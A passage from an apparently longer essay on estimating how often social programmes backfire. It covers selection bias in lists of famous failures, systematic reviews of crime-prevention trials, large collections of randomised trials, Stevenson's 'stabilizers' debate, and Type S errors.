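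Dropping the 40 unresolved cases gives a rate of 10 harmful cases out of 60, or 17%, which is correct only if the unresolved cases were harmful at the same rate as the rest. That assumption is reasonable if the cases are unresolved for a reason unrelated to how they turned out, such as a fire in an archive. It is doubtful for most of history, since quick, local harm is much easier to trace than harm that is slow and spread out.

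If slow harms are the main reason that cases go unresolved, the coder can assume that the 40 were harmful *at least* as often as the others, which puts the rate between 17% and 50%. In samples where courts and journalists investigate every disaster, the unresolved cases may mostly be programmes that nobody complained about. The coder could then assume that they were harmful *at most* as often as the others, which would put the rate between 10% and 17%. The coder needs evidence about why the cases are unresolved before choosing either assumption.

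Another option is to assume that no more than half of the unresolved cases were harmful, on the grounds that planners do at least as well as a coin toss. This lowers the upper limit to 30%. The assumption is fair for the immediate effects of an intervention whose mechanism people understand well, such as a vaccine. Over centuries it is circular, because the estimate is partly meant to test whether planners do better than a coin toss.

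Research can narrow the range with weaker assumptions. The coder could pick 10 of the 40 unresolved cases at random and pay historians to study them closely. Suppose they find 3 harmful and 5 beneficial, and cannot settle the other 2. Then an estimated 30% to 50% of the unresolved cases were harmful, which puts the overall rate between 22% and 30%. Ten cases is a small sample, so these ranges are uncertain, but a larger sample would reduce the error. Random selection is essential, because historians would probably choose the cases with the best records.

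None of this helps much if nearly every case is unresolved, as may happen over a horizon of several centuries. If 95 of 100 cases are unresolved, the range of possible error rates is 95 percentage points wide, and any precise estimate comes almost entirely from the assumptions. A shorter horizon would leave fewer cases unresolved and narrow the range.

### A coding sheet

The coder should fill in a separate line for each outcome and end date, since the same intervention may have a clear sign on one line and an unknown sign on another. Like the standard, the comparator goes in before anyone looks at the outcome. Here is how the sheet might look for four cases:

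| Intervention and outcome | Comparator | Evidence for the comparator | Code | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drainage laws: land values after each law | No drainage district | Drier counties in the same state | Benefit | Medium, because counties may differ in other ways |
| Campaign against arsenic wells in Bangladesh: child deaths after it began | Families keep using their wells | Households with clean wells in the same villages | Harm | Fairly high |
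| Elixirs of life: health of the people who took them | Not taking them | Known toxicity of mercury and arsenic | Harm | High |
| Search for an elixir: deaths and benefits from gunpowder by 1800 | Someone else finds the mixture at an unknown later date | Speculation | Unresolved | None in either sign |

Coders should mark a case "unresolved" whenever informed people could reasonably disagree about the sign, and it should not count as half a harm or as no effect. They should also record their confidence, because the settled cases can be wrong too. If 6 of the 60 settled codes in the earlier example were mistaken, the rate could be as low as 4% (if all six were wrongly coded as harmful) or as high as 56% (if all six were wrongly coded as beneficial).

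## Why lists of famous backfires cannot give a rate

After choosing a standard, a comparator and an end date, a coder needs cases. The quickest source is one of the lists of backfires compiled by criminologists, psychologists and policy writers. These lists prove that well-meant programmes sometimes do harm, and the better ones help explain why. But they cannot show how common harm is, because their compilers were looking for harmful cases.

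### How a case gets onto a list

The criminologist Joan McCord made the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study famous by tracing its participants thirty years later. *Cures That Harm* (McCord, 2003) covers this study and other crime prevention programmes, five types in all, that seemed promising in rationale, design and execution but harmed some participants. McCord wanted to persuade evaluators to check programmes for safety as well as effectiveness.

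Surprising or ironic cases are more likely to make these lists. Most people assume that a prevention programme is useless at worst, so one that increases crime is worth writing about and one that changes nothing usually isn't. Scared Straight programmes took teenagers into prisons so that inmates could frighten them out of crime, but in some trials those teenagers went on to offend more than the ones who stayed at home. Grabosky, in *Unintended Consequences of Crime Prevention*, includes in his account of the Cambridge-Somerville programme that both participants and administrators had praised it. According to Welsh and Rocque (2014), in *When crime prevention harms*, the same study also appears in a 2005 review of five harmful youth programmes. Anyone who reads all three publications may mistake repeated accounts of the same study for additional evidence.

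Some lists also assign blame. *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, from the American Council on Science and Health, blames environmental and consumer organisations for starting many of the scares and the mass media for spreading them. Other lists are useful to a cause. Police1, a website for police officers, reports that a co-founder of the American Society of Evidence-Based Policing cites McCord's article as the main reason for the society's advocacy. Even if the cause is good, campaigners have little reason to collect programmes that did nothing.

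Academic searches can have the same problem. Osman, McLachlan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Behavioural Changes That Fail*, searched for studies of nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented) and other attempts to change behaviour. They kept only articles that mentioned backfires, spillovers, rebounds or boomerang effects, which left 65 studies, and sorted the failures into eight useful types. They also called failed interventions "surprisingly common", but a search for failures can't show how common they are without the total number of trials run.

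The same gap undermines comparisons between types of intervention. About 40% of the 65 studies involved telling people how their peers behave. The university's press release, which ran in Medical Xpress as *Nudges fail more often than is reported, experts warn* (2020), concluded that some types of intervention were more likely to fail than others. But suppose researchers had run 1,000 trials, 400 of them with peer comparisons, and 6.5% had failed both among those 400 and among the other 600. Peer comparisons would then account for 26 of the 65 failures, or 40%, only because researchers had tried them so often.

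### The size of the bias

Suppose that 5% of programmes are harmful and that list-makers are 20 times as likely to pick a harmful programme as any other. Out of 1,000 programmes, 50 are harmful and 950 are not. If list-makers pick 20% of the harmful programmes and 1% of the others, their list will contain on average 10 harmful programmes and 9.5 others, so about 51% of the programmes on it will be harmful.

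In general, if *h* is the true share of harmful programmes and list-makers are *k* times as likely to pick a harmful one, the harmful share of the list is

*hk* / (*hk* + 1 − *h*).

The 1% cancels out, so the size of the list makes no difference. With *k* = 20, a true rate of 1% appears as 17% and a true rate of 20% appears as 83%. If the list-maker includes only harmful cases, as McCord did, the list is 100% harmful whatever the true rate is. Collecting more cases in the same way would reduce the random error but not this bias.

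The formula also works for lists of successes. Osman and colleagues mention a catalogue of behavioural interventions from 22 countries that the OECD compiled to showcase what had worked. If harmful programmes were a twentieth as likely as others to enter such a catalogue, a true harm rate of 5% would appear as about 0.3%.

To work back from a list to the true rate, the formula needs an estimate of *k*. If half the programmes on a list are harmful, the true rate is 17% when *k* is 5 but 2% when *k* is 50. Estimating *k* means finding out how many harmful and harmless programmes never made the list, and anyone who knew that could calculate the rate directly.

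### Harms that never reach a list

List-makers also miss many harmful programmes. For two of the five types, court volunteers and healthy group activities for young people, McCord found attractive research designs but no published results. She attributed this to a strong bias against reporting that well-meant programmes do harm. Even when independent evaluators write up bad results, she said, editors may reject their reports for having no constructive value.

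Sometimes nobody measures the harm. McCord criticised evaluators who rely on clients' expressions of gratitude, since people can be grateful for something that hurt them. Other evaluations measure too few outcomes. A programme that reduces crime may also contribute to mental illness or heavy drinking, which an evaluation that measures only crime would miss. Short follow-ups also miss slow harms, and Welsh and Rocque say that follow-ups of 6 or 12 months are the norm in crime prevention.

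These omissions do not cancel the bias towards famous harm. If researchers discover only a fraction *d* of the harmful programmes and the rest pass as harmless, the formula applies to *hd* instead of *h*. With *k* = 20, a list in which 51% of programmes are recorded as harmful could come from a true rate of 5% if researchers discover every harm, or 20% if they discover a quarter. The list can therefore exaggerate the share of programmes *known* to be harmful while failing to identify most of the harmful ones.

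### A count from systematic reviews

Welsh and Rocque built on McCord's work but chose their cases differently. They started from systematic reviews, in which researchers search for every study of a question that meets stated criteria, including unpublished theses and government reports. The Campbell Collaboration, an international network that publishes such reviews on social policy, had issued 34 on crime and justice. Welsh and Rocque excluded 19 of them for reasons that did not depend on whether the programmes had worked: ten dealt with places instead of people, four did not concern interventions, three had no crime outcomes, one covered studies without control groups, and one gave too little information about its studies.

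The other 15 reviews covered 574 studies with 645 separate effect sizes. Welsh and Rocque counted an effect as harmful if the people in the programme did significantly worse on crime than the control group at the latest follow-up. By that rule, 232 effects were desirable, 391 were null and 22 were harmful. Each harmful effect came from a different study, so the estimated base rate was 3.8% of studies (3.4% of effect sizes), without adjusting for harmful results that arose by chance.

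| Type of programme | Studies | With a harmful effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scared Straight | 7 | 2 (29%) |
| Second responder (a follow-up visit after police attend a family dispute) | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| Boot camps | 32 | 5 (16%) |
| Court-ordered treatment for domestic violence | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Custodial compared with non-custodial sentences | 23 | 2 (9%) |
| Drug treatment in prison | 55 | 4 (7%) |
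| Drug courts | 154 | 5 (3%) |
| Anti-bullying programmes in schools | 53 | 1 (2%) |
| Seven other types, including mentoring and early parent training | 230 | 0 |

McCord's article showed that such harm happens, and Welsh and Rocque estimated how often, so the two do not conflict. But a reader who knew only the article might expect a far higher rate than one in 26. The reader might also expect drug courts to be fairly safe and boot camps dangerous, but could not tell from the harmful cases alone, because each type supplied five. Drug courts had nearly five times as many studies, so a much smaller share of them found harm.

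None of the 15 reviews included the two best-known harmful cases, the Cambridge-Somerville study and the Adolescent Transitions Program, so neither is among the 574. Welsh and Rocque judged it imprudent to add them afterwards. Adding both would have changed the rate only slightly, to 24 out of 576, or 4.2%. But nobody had searched for the little-known harmless programmes that the reviews had also missed, so adding only these two would have brought back the bias that the design was meant to avoid.

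Fifteen of the 22 studies that found harm were unpublished, so a search of journals alone would have found only seven. This fits McCord's complaint about missing results, but it doesn't prove that journals reject harmful findings, since many of the studies that found no harm may also have been unpublished.

The 3.8% also depends on how the studies are coded. Ten of the 22 studies reported null or positive results on other outcomes, and without those ten the rate would be about 2%. If the 391 null effects count as unresolved, the harmful share could be anywhere from 3.4% to 64%.

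Selection also affects this count, because a programme could enter it only if somebody had evaluated it against a control group and the Campbell Collaboration had reviewed programmes of its type. Twenty of the 22 harmful studies were American. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which maps evidence on development policy, rates its confidence in Welsh and Rocque's review as low. Their figure is best read as a rough rate for evaluated programmes aimed at individual offenders, families and children, mostly in the United States.

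The count also casts doubt on an explanation that scholars drew from the famous cases. McCord thought programmes often backfire because they put young offenders together, where they encourage each other to offend. All four harmful juvenile programmes that Welsh and Rocque could classify by format worked with groups, but so do many successful ones. Also, 17 of the 22 studies that found harm were of adults, some of whom received the programme individually.

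### A list of alleged false alarms

Some lists contain cases that don't belong there. Critics of precautionary regulation, in which a government acts against a suspected danger before the evidence is conclusive, have compiled many examples of rules they consider needless. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) gathered 88 alleged false alarms from the literature and from interviews, and checked each one. Only four qualified as genuine, meaning that a regulator had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67–95%) that the activity had not posed it.

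Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, list all 88 with their verdicts:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is uncertain or in dispute | 32 | Mobile phones |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Acting against one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
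| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu vaccination in 1976 |

The swine flu case began when twelve soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated before it became clear that no epidemic was coming, and the programme caused some deaths. The other three cases were warning labels on saccharin, the slow approval of food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a blight returned.

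Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Only four of the 88 accusations of false alarm (4.5%) passed a strict test, which is a poor record for the critics, partly because of their sources. The American Council on Science and Health's list alone is a source for 28 of the 88 cases. But the 4.5% doesn't measure how many precautionary rules were unnecessary. Estimating that share would require a list of all such rules, including obscure ones that nobody bothered to attack.

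Hansen and Tickner also say that false alarms are rare compared with real dangers that governments ignored. Much of their evidence for the ignored dangers comes from case studies that the European Environment Agency collected in 2001, all of which describe ignored dangers. The agency's editors had invited industry representatives to submit false alarms but received no suitable examples. This is weak evidence that false alarms are hard to find, but counts from two such different searches cannot show which mistake is more common.

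The verdicts are open to dispute. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that Hansen and colleagues called some risks real without evidence of harm, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. Such criteria could hide false alarms. Even by the original coding, 32 of the 88 cases are unresolved, so as many as 41% of the 88 could be genuine false alarms.

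A false alarm is also not the same as a sign error. A needless warning label may do almost no harm, and Hansen and Tickner argue that the saccharin scare encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners. A rule against a real danger is a sign error if it creates a larger danger. A complete ban on nitrites, for instance, could have prevented some cancers but caused more botulism. American regulators instead required less nitrite, along with an additive that blocks the formation of carcinogens.

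### Building a sampling frame

The remedy is to start from a sampling frame, a list of cases chosen without regard to how they turned out. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used something close to one. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he took 31 public controversies about technology from 1948 to 1971, identified by an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, and judged them with decades of hindsight. Lawless had published his list in the 1970s, so later evidence could not have affected his choices. The list included both true and false warnings, so Mazur could compare them. Warnings from scientists at orthodox institutions proved true more than twice as often as those from officials or citizen advocates. His results apply only to alarms that became controversial.

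Trial registries are a good sampling frame for tested programmes, but they omit programmes that nobody tested. Researchers enter a trial in a public database, ideally before they recruit anyone, and the entry remains even if they never publish the results. The coder should check the registration date, because a researcher who registers a trial late may already know how it went.

Instead of a list of famous backfires, a coder could use all the grants that a funder made in a given period. The applications usually state what the funder hoped to achieve, so the coder has a record of the expected effect, and applicants who narrowly missed a grant may serve as a comparison group. A coder could also use all the laws that a legislature passed in one session, since the debates record what supporters expected. But few grants or laws have a control group, so many cases would probably remain unresolved.

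To build a frame, the coder first writes a rule for which cases belong that does not depend on results. "Every grant for adult literacy between 1990 and 1994" works, but "every major literacy initiative" does not, because people may call a programme major on account of what it led to. The period must also be far enough back for the chosen horizon, so a twenty-year rate in 2026 needs interventions from 2006 or earlier.

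If there are too many cases to study, the coder draws a random sample. A sample of 200 with 10 sign errors gives a rate of 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 9%. A sample of 20 would be nearly useless for an event this rare. The coder then tries to trace every case in the sample, including those with no publications. Cases that left no trace stay in the total as unresolved.

Famous backfires can still be useful if the coder controls how likely they are to enter the sample. Suppose a funder made 1,000 grants and 40 of them led to complaints. The coder studies all 40 and a random 48 of the other 960, and finds 20 sign errors among the 40 and 2 among the 48. Each of the 48 represents 20 grants, so the estimated total is 20 + 2 × 20 = 60 sign errors, a rate of 6%. Counting all 88 cases equally would give 22 sign errors, a rate of 25%.

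## What large collections of trials show about programme effects

When a funder commissions trials and publishes them all, the trials form a sampling frame, because the funder chose the programmes before anyone knew the results. Researchers have gathered several such collections. On average, their programmes do a little good, but most summaries give only the number of successes and don't separate harmful programmes from the rest.

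### Rossi's metallic laws

For a long time the best-known general statement about programme effects was a set of aphorisms by the American sociologist Peter Rossi. Rossi (1987), in *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules*, summed up two decades of evaluations in four "laws", which he named after materials of differing durability:

- The iron law: the expected value of any assessment of a large social programme's net impact is zero.
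- The stainless steel law: the better the design of the assessment, the more likely it is to find no effect.
- The brass law: programmes that try to change individuals are especially likely to have no effect.
- The zinc law: only programmes that are likely to fail get evaluated.

Rossi's iron law meant that, before seeing any evidence about a large programme, one should guess that its net impact, meaning its effect relative to the comparator, is zero. Rossi did not apply the law to small demonstrations or to programmes that their own designers ran.

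Selection can explain the stainless steel law. People who join a programme may have been about to improve anyway, or staff may pick people who are already improving. Random assignment removes both advantages. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019), in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*, cite a comparison of educational studies in which the average effect was 0.16 SD with random assignment and 0.23 SD without it.

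Rossi called the laws slightly overdrawn and listed exceptions, including old-age pensions and Medicare, which had greatly improved the lives of older Americans, and psychotherapy, whose patients did a third of a standard deviation better than controls. He also said that a few evaluations had found effects in the wrong direction, but gave no number.

Sixteen years later, in *The “Iron Law of Evaluation” Reconsidered*, Rossi (2003) said the paper had caused him considerable embarrassment. The laws appeared to rest on data, but he had only formed a strong impression from reading many reports. He still knew of no study of all evaluations, or a reasonable sample of them. Quite a large number of good evaluations now found substantial effects, although he thought that most still found little or nothing, and he no longer took the iron and stainless steel laws seriously as first stated. He added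 that small organisations without the money or skill to evaluate programmes properly carried out most evaluations, so there was no evidence either way about the worth of many programmes.

Later evaluators have kept the main point of Rossi's iron law. Brown (2023), in *2020 Rossi Award Lecture*, calls it somewhat overstated but says failures far outnumber successes. Besharov (2024), in *Program Evaluation's Path to Greater Policy Relevance*, describes Rossi's laws as a humorous exaggeration.

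### The collections

In 2010 Jon Baron and Isabel Sawhill reviewed the ten most recent randomised trials of large federal social programmes. They reported that nine had "weak or no positive effects" and one had a modest benefit (Liebman 2024, *When ‘Can’t Miss’ Programs Fail*). Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews programme evaluations, later looked for every case in which the US government had commissioned a large trial of an entire programme authorised by Congress. It found 13 cases, in which one programme had sizeable effects, one had modest effects and 11 were disappointing.

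The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, tests smaller interventions such as curricula, software and teacher training. *Randomized Controlled Trials Commissioned by the Institute of Education Sciences Since 2002* (Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, 2013) covers 90 interventions. Straight Talk on Evidence reports that close to 90% of them had weak or no positive effects. It puts the share at about 75% for interventions that the Department of Labor tested in trials with results reported between 1992 and 2013.

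These counts help funders judge how often a programme is worth expanding. They are nearly useless for estimating sign error, because "weak or no positive effects" covers small gains, no difference and harm. If 90% of interventions fall into that category, the sign-error rate could be anything from 0% to 90%.

Lortie-Forgues and Inglis analysed every eligible trial from two funders, Britain's Education Endowment Foundation and a centre within the Institute of Education Sciences. Both funders require independent evaluators, outcomes chosen in advance, and publication whatever the result. The 141 trials included 1.2 million pupils. The average effect was 0.06 SD and the median 0.03 SD, with estimates running from −0.16 to 0.74. About 65% of the estimates were positive, and 23% were significantly positive. The trials were large, with a median of 2,386 pupils, but the average 95% interval was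 0.30 SD wide, five times the average effect.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers 126 trials of behavioural nudges, such as reworded letters and reminders, involving 23 million people. The collection includes all the trials run by two of the largest American "nudge units", teams that test such changes for governments. The average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, an 8% increase, compared with an average of 8.7 points in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap.

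Technology companies run far more trials than governments do. Straight Talk on Evidence, citing a 2012 book by Jim Manzi, reports that 80–90% of 13,000 trials of new products and strategies at Google and Microsoft found no significant effect. The remaining 10–20% could include losses as well as gains. A company that finds a loss can drop the change before launch, so a harmful result in such a trial often means that a sign error was avoided.

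In criminal justice, David Farrington and Brandon Welsh collected 122 trials from about fifty years of research, each with at least 100 participants, a measure of offending and a report in English. In *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World*, Stevenson (2023) calculates from their tables that 77 of the estimates (63%) pointed in the desired direction and 29 (24%) were significantly beneficial. She calls this "better than a coin flip, but not much." But if none of the programmes had any effect, chance would produce 77 or more favourable estimates only about one time in 400. Favourable estimates may also outnumber unfavourable ones partly because some unfavourable trials were never written up.

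| Collection | How the trials were chosen | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Sawhill | Ten most recent trials of large federal programmes | 10 | 1 modest benefit, 9 weak or none |
| Straight Talk on Evidence | All large trials of entire federal programmes that the government commissioned | 13 | 1 sizeable benefit, 1 modest, 11 disappointing |
| Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy | Institute of Education Sciences trials since 2002 | 90 interventions | Close to 90% weak or none |
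| Lortie-Forgues and Inglis | All eligible school trials from two funders | 141 | Average 0.06 SD, range −0.16 to 0.74; 65% above zero, 23% significantly |
| DellaVigna and Linos | All trials by two nudge units | 126 | Average 1.4 points, clearly above zero |
| Google and Microsoft | Company trials, reported second-hand | 13,000 | 80–90% with no significant effect |
| Farrington and Welsh | Crime trials in English with 100 or more people | 122 | 63% in the desired direction, 24% significantly |

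The rows overlap, so their totals should not be added together. They also use different criteria for success. In Lortie-Forgues and Inglis's collection, 29% of the American school trials had significantly positive effects, whereas only about 10% of interventions in the Coalition's count did better than "weak". Part of the gap probably arises because a statistically significant effect can still be weak.

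### What an average near zero says about sign

The iron law is a claim about the average effect of programmes. That average could be near zero because almost every programme does nothing, or because half of them help and half do the same amount of harm.

The difference shows up in the spread of the results, if the trials are precise enough. The table gives the expected results for three imaginary sets of 100 programmes, each set with an average effect of zero. Each programme has one trial, with a 95% interval 0.30 SD wide, like the average school trial.

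| True effects | Significantly positive | Null | Significantly negative | SD of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | 2.5 | 95 | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| Half +0.05 SD, half −0.05 SD | 5 | 90 | 5 | 0.09 |
| Half +0.2 SD, half −0.2 SD | 37 | 26 | 37 | 0.21 |

If half of the programmes are harmful and effects are 0.2 SD, the set is easy to distinguish from a set of programmes that do nothing. With effects of 0.05 SD, 100 trials would barely show the difference. A sign-error rate of 50% is therefore compatible with almost entirely null results. The harms would also be small, which matters when deciding whether to worry about them.

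The school trials show that at least some programmes have an effect. If none did, about 3 or 4 of the 141 trials would be significantly positive by chance, but about 32 were. Some programmes also work better than others, since Lortie-Forgues and Inglis estimate that 68% of the variation in the trials' results is not due to chance. The number of significant results can't show this on its own, because a uniform small benefit would produce about as many. They calculate that if every programme raised scores by 0.06 SD, the average trial would have a 23% chance of detecting it, which matches the share of trials that were significantly positive.

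Some programmes may be worse than what they replaced. About 35% of the estimates were zero or negative, but this is not the share of programmes that do harm, because a programme with a small true benefit will often get a negative estimate by chance. No estimate was below −0.16 SD, while the highest was 0.74 SD, and a few large gains pull the average above the median. Calculating a harm rate from the average and spread also requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

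Lortie-Forgues and Inglis also tested whether each trial's data fitted a benefit better than no effect. The data fitted a benefit better in 23% of trials, fitted no effect better in 38%, and were uninformative in 40%. The test had no category for harm. If pupils in a programme fell well behind the controls, the data would fit no effect better than a benefit, so the 38% may include some harmful programmes.

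The meaning of a zero effect also depends on the comparison, which in most of these trials is with the services people would usually get. In the trial of Head Start, the federal preschool programme, about a third of the control children attended some other preschool, according to research that Stevenson cites. A disappointing result may therefore mean that Head Start was about as good as the alternatives, and it could still be much better than no preschool.

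### Stevenson's argument

Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor at the University of Virginia, concludes from the criminal justice trials that most interventions researchers can test in a randomised trial have little or no lasting effect, and that those that succeed in one place usually fail elsewhere. She describes the social world as full of "stabilizers", social and economic forces that push people back onto the path they were already on. A job-training programme may provide temporary work, but whatever made it hard for the person to find a job before is still there afterwards. She considers "cascades", in which a small push sets off a series of improvements, rare.

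Her best evidence comes from promising programmes that researchers tested again. Rossi's exceptions to the iron law included a Minneapolis experiment in which men arrested after a domestic assault were less likely to reoffend. The government then funded six replications, and only one found a significant benefit. Project HOPE, a Hawaiian probation scheme with immediate but short jail stays for violations, spread to at least 160 places after a successful trial, but trials at five further sites found no detectable improvement on ordinary probation. A Chicago programme taught teenagers to slow down before reacting. It greatly reduced violent arrests among its first participants but had almost no effect on later groups. Summer jobs for teenagers have done better. Several trials found less involvement with the justice system, but not higher wages afterwards.

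Stevenson limits the claim to interventions of modest scope with indirect effects, since direct effects, such as food relieving hunger, are clear without a trial. She extends the claim to other fields, noting that microcredit brought little or no net benefit in most places. In the Social Science Space interview *Megan Stevenson on Why Interventions in the Criminal Justice System Don't Work*, she says that people are already building the best lives they can within their constraints, which makes it hard for an outsider to improve those lives.

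She does not discuss what this would mean for sign errors, but if an intervention's good effects disappear because people return to their old path, many bad effects should disappear for the same reason. Harm would then be most worrying where it cannot be undone, as with a death or a criminal record. This is only an inference, and the Scared Straight trials show that a brief intervention can do measurable damage.

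### The replies

*The Hubris of Social Scientists*, published in the online magazine Vital City, accepts that most trials find little but blames researchers' expectations rather than the structure of society. Most new ideas fail in every field, including medicine, where fewer than 2% of the drugs that academics study in the laboratory reach the market. Social problems are also very old, so earlier generations have probably adopted the most effective remedies already. The remaining ones are likely to have modest effects, which small trials miss. Studies of health insurance generally found no effect on mortality until researchers examined samples of over 4 million and nearly 9 million people and found that it saved lives.

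Stevenson responds to the objection that the trials are small. She argues that even if each had only a 40% chance of detecting a worthwhile effect, at least 40% of them should have found one if it existed, but only 24% did. This is evidence against the idea that most programmes have large effects. It is much weaker evidence against small effects, because the school trials had on average only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 SD, and a typical crime trial may be no better.

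In the arrest experiments, a null average result concealed harm to some people. Stevenson says the pooled data showed no consistent or large effect. Vital City's *The Precautionary Principle* replies that a pooled analysis of five of the replications found no statistically significant effect on recidivism, but did find that arrest reduced new victimisation by 25% on average. It argues that most policymakers would consider a reduction of that size practically significant. Vital City's *Causal Research* notes that the trials were not exact copies, because each city compared arrest with its own existing practice. It also reports that the combined results showed who gained from mandatory arrest and who suffered from it, and that the researchers recommended repealing the laws "to avoid unintended consequences".

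Other critics dispute the standard for success. In *Is Transformational Change the Only Thing That Matters?*, published in Vital City, Aaron Chalfin says that better street lighting, police patrols in high-crime spots and summer jobs have all reduced crime, and asks why a 5% or 10% improvement should count as failure. In *Knowledge Generation and Uncertainty in an Unpredictable Social World*, Pyle (2023) notes that Stevenson never specifies how many programmes would have to work to prove her wrong. Stevenson told Social Science Space that the strongest criticism she had heard was that a few things do work, replicate and scale up, so researchers should keep looking for them.

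Both sides accept that large, lasting benefits are rare among small programmes. They disagree only over whether the other programmes have small benefits or none, and most of the trials are too imprecise to settle this.

### Exemplary programmes that failed

Liebman, who has worked as a federal budget official, is struck by how often even the most admired programmes fail. The Camden Coalition, which had featured in *The New Yorker*, coordinated care for people who used health services very heavily. A trial of it found no meaningful effect. Neither did a trial of South Carolina's expansion of Nurse-Family Partnership, a home-visiting programme near the top of nearly every list of proven interventions. Liebman says these programmes paid plenty of attention to delivery, which is often blamed when programmes fail.

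He offers several other explanations. The earlier successes may have been flukes that researchers picked out from many null results, or the world may have changed since. The control group may have received similar help, or the trial may have been too small or measured the wrong outcomes. Only some of these explanations mean the programme does nothing, and none implies that it does harm.

Liebman also suggests adding a third group to most trials that would receive cash equal to the programme's cost. He thinks there is a good chance that cash would often beat the best programme anyone can design. Using cash as the comparison would change the sign-error rate a great deal. A programme that costs $5,000 per family and gives each family benefits worth $2,000 is a success compared with doing nothing but a sign error compared with cash.

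### Which programmes get tested

All these figures come from programmes that somebody chose to test, which is the subject of Rossi's zinc law. He admitted that nobody could verify the law literally, because an untested programme has to be tested before anyone can be fairly sure it works. He argued that officials do not pay for an evaluation when they feel certain of the answer. No one had rigorously evaluated whether Social Security raises the incomes of retired people, since it obviously does. The government ran trials of a guaranteed income mainly to measure suspected side effects, such as people working less or divorcing more often.

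If programmes that go untested because they seem obviously good really are less likely to do harm, trials will overstate how often programmes do harm. Suppose a government runs 1,000 programmes and tests only the 600 it has doubts about. If 8% of those 600 and 1% of the other 400 do harm, the rate among tested programmes is 8%, but the rate across all programmes is 5.2%.

People can also be wrong about which programmes are obviously good. If 12% of the programmes that seemed obviously good did harm, the true rate of harm would be 9.6%, but the rate in the trials would still be 8%. The extra harm would go unnoticed because nobody was checking for it. The untested tubewells in Bangladesh are an example.

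Funders and researchers also select in the opposite direction. The Education Endowment Foundation asks applicants for evidence that their idea is promising, and researchers tend to replicate programmes that have already succeeded once. These collections therefore mostly contain trials of programmes that looked good enough to justify paying for a trial, but not so good that a trial seemed pointless.

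Collections of trials also tend to leave out large policy changes. A researcher can randomly assign people to receive $5,000, but cannot randomly abolish prisons. Pyle argues that the bigger a policy change is, the less credible the available evidence about it tends to be. Stevenson accepts that systemic reform comes with "all its uncertainties", and Philip Cook and Jens Ludwig, whose reply appears in Conversable Economist's *Pushback on Pessimism about Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024), call it a giant leap into the unknown. The low rates of measured harm in trials of modest programmes, such as the 3.8% that Welsh and Rocque found in crime prevention, therefore give little reassurance about reforms on that scale.

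## Separating true harm from chance in trial results

The 3.8% from Welsh and Rocque is the share of studies that found statistically significant harm. As an estimate of how often interventions truly cause harm, it can be too high because it includes flukes, or too low because it leaves out real harms that produced null results.

At the 5% level, 2.5% of programmes with no effect will look harmful by chance and another 2.5% will look beneficial. If all 391 null results among the 645 crime prevention effects came from programmes that did nothing, there were about 412 such programmes, since 95% of 412 is 391. About 10 of the 412 would have looked harmful, so 12 of the 22 harms would be real, a rate of 1.8%.

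The error in the other direction can be much larger. An estimate's standard error is the typical size of its chance error. If a programme does harm equal to one standard error, its trial will find significant harm only about 17% of the time, so a count of significant harms would miss about 83 of every 100 such programmes.

Welsh and Rocque say they cannot rule out sampling error for the types of programme with only a small share of harmful results. Sampling error is a poor explanation for boot camps, where 5 of 43 effects were harmful. If boot camps had no effect, chance would produce five or more harmful results about once in 230 times. For Scared Straight, where two of seven effects were harmful, chance would produce two or more about once in 80 times, which is less remarkable in a search across 15 types of programme. But both harmful Scared Straight results came from randomised experiments,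 whereas all five for boot camps, and 19 of the 22 overall, came from non-randomised studies, where the groups may have differed from the start.

### Type S errors

Chance can also produce a statistically significant estimate that a helpful programme is harmful, or that a harmful one is helpful. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a Type S (sign) error. It differs from a sign error, which is a mistake in choosing an intervention rather than in estimating its effect. The Type S error rate is the probability that a statistically significant estimate has the opposite sign to the true effect.

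One of Gelman and Carlin's cases is a survey before the 2012 American presidential election in which voting preferences differed by 17 percentage points between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of about 8.1 points. They thought a true difference of 2 points was at the upper end of what was plausible, because few voters change sides during a campaign.

With that standard error, an estimate is significant only if it is more than 15.9 points from zero (1.96 × 8.1). If the true difference is 2 points, a repeat of the study would land above +15.9 about 4.3% of the time and below −15.9 about 1.4% of the time. Its power, the chance of a significant result, is therefore about 5.7%. Of its significant results, 24% (1.4/5.7) would have the wrong sign, and on average they would exaggerate the difference almost tenfold. The same arithmetic applies to a trial of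 a job programme that raised employment by 2 points.

The assumed true effect has to come from outside the study, and the estimated probability of a sign error is sensitive to it. Gelman and Carlin also examined a study claiming that attractive parents have more daughters. A significant result from that study would have the wrong sign 19% of the time if the true difference were 1 percentage point, and 46% of the time if it were 0.1 points.

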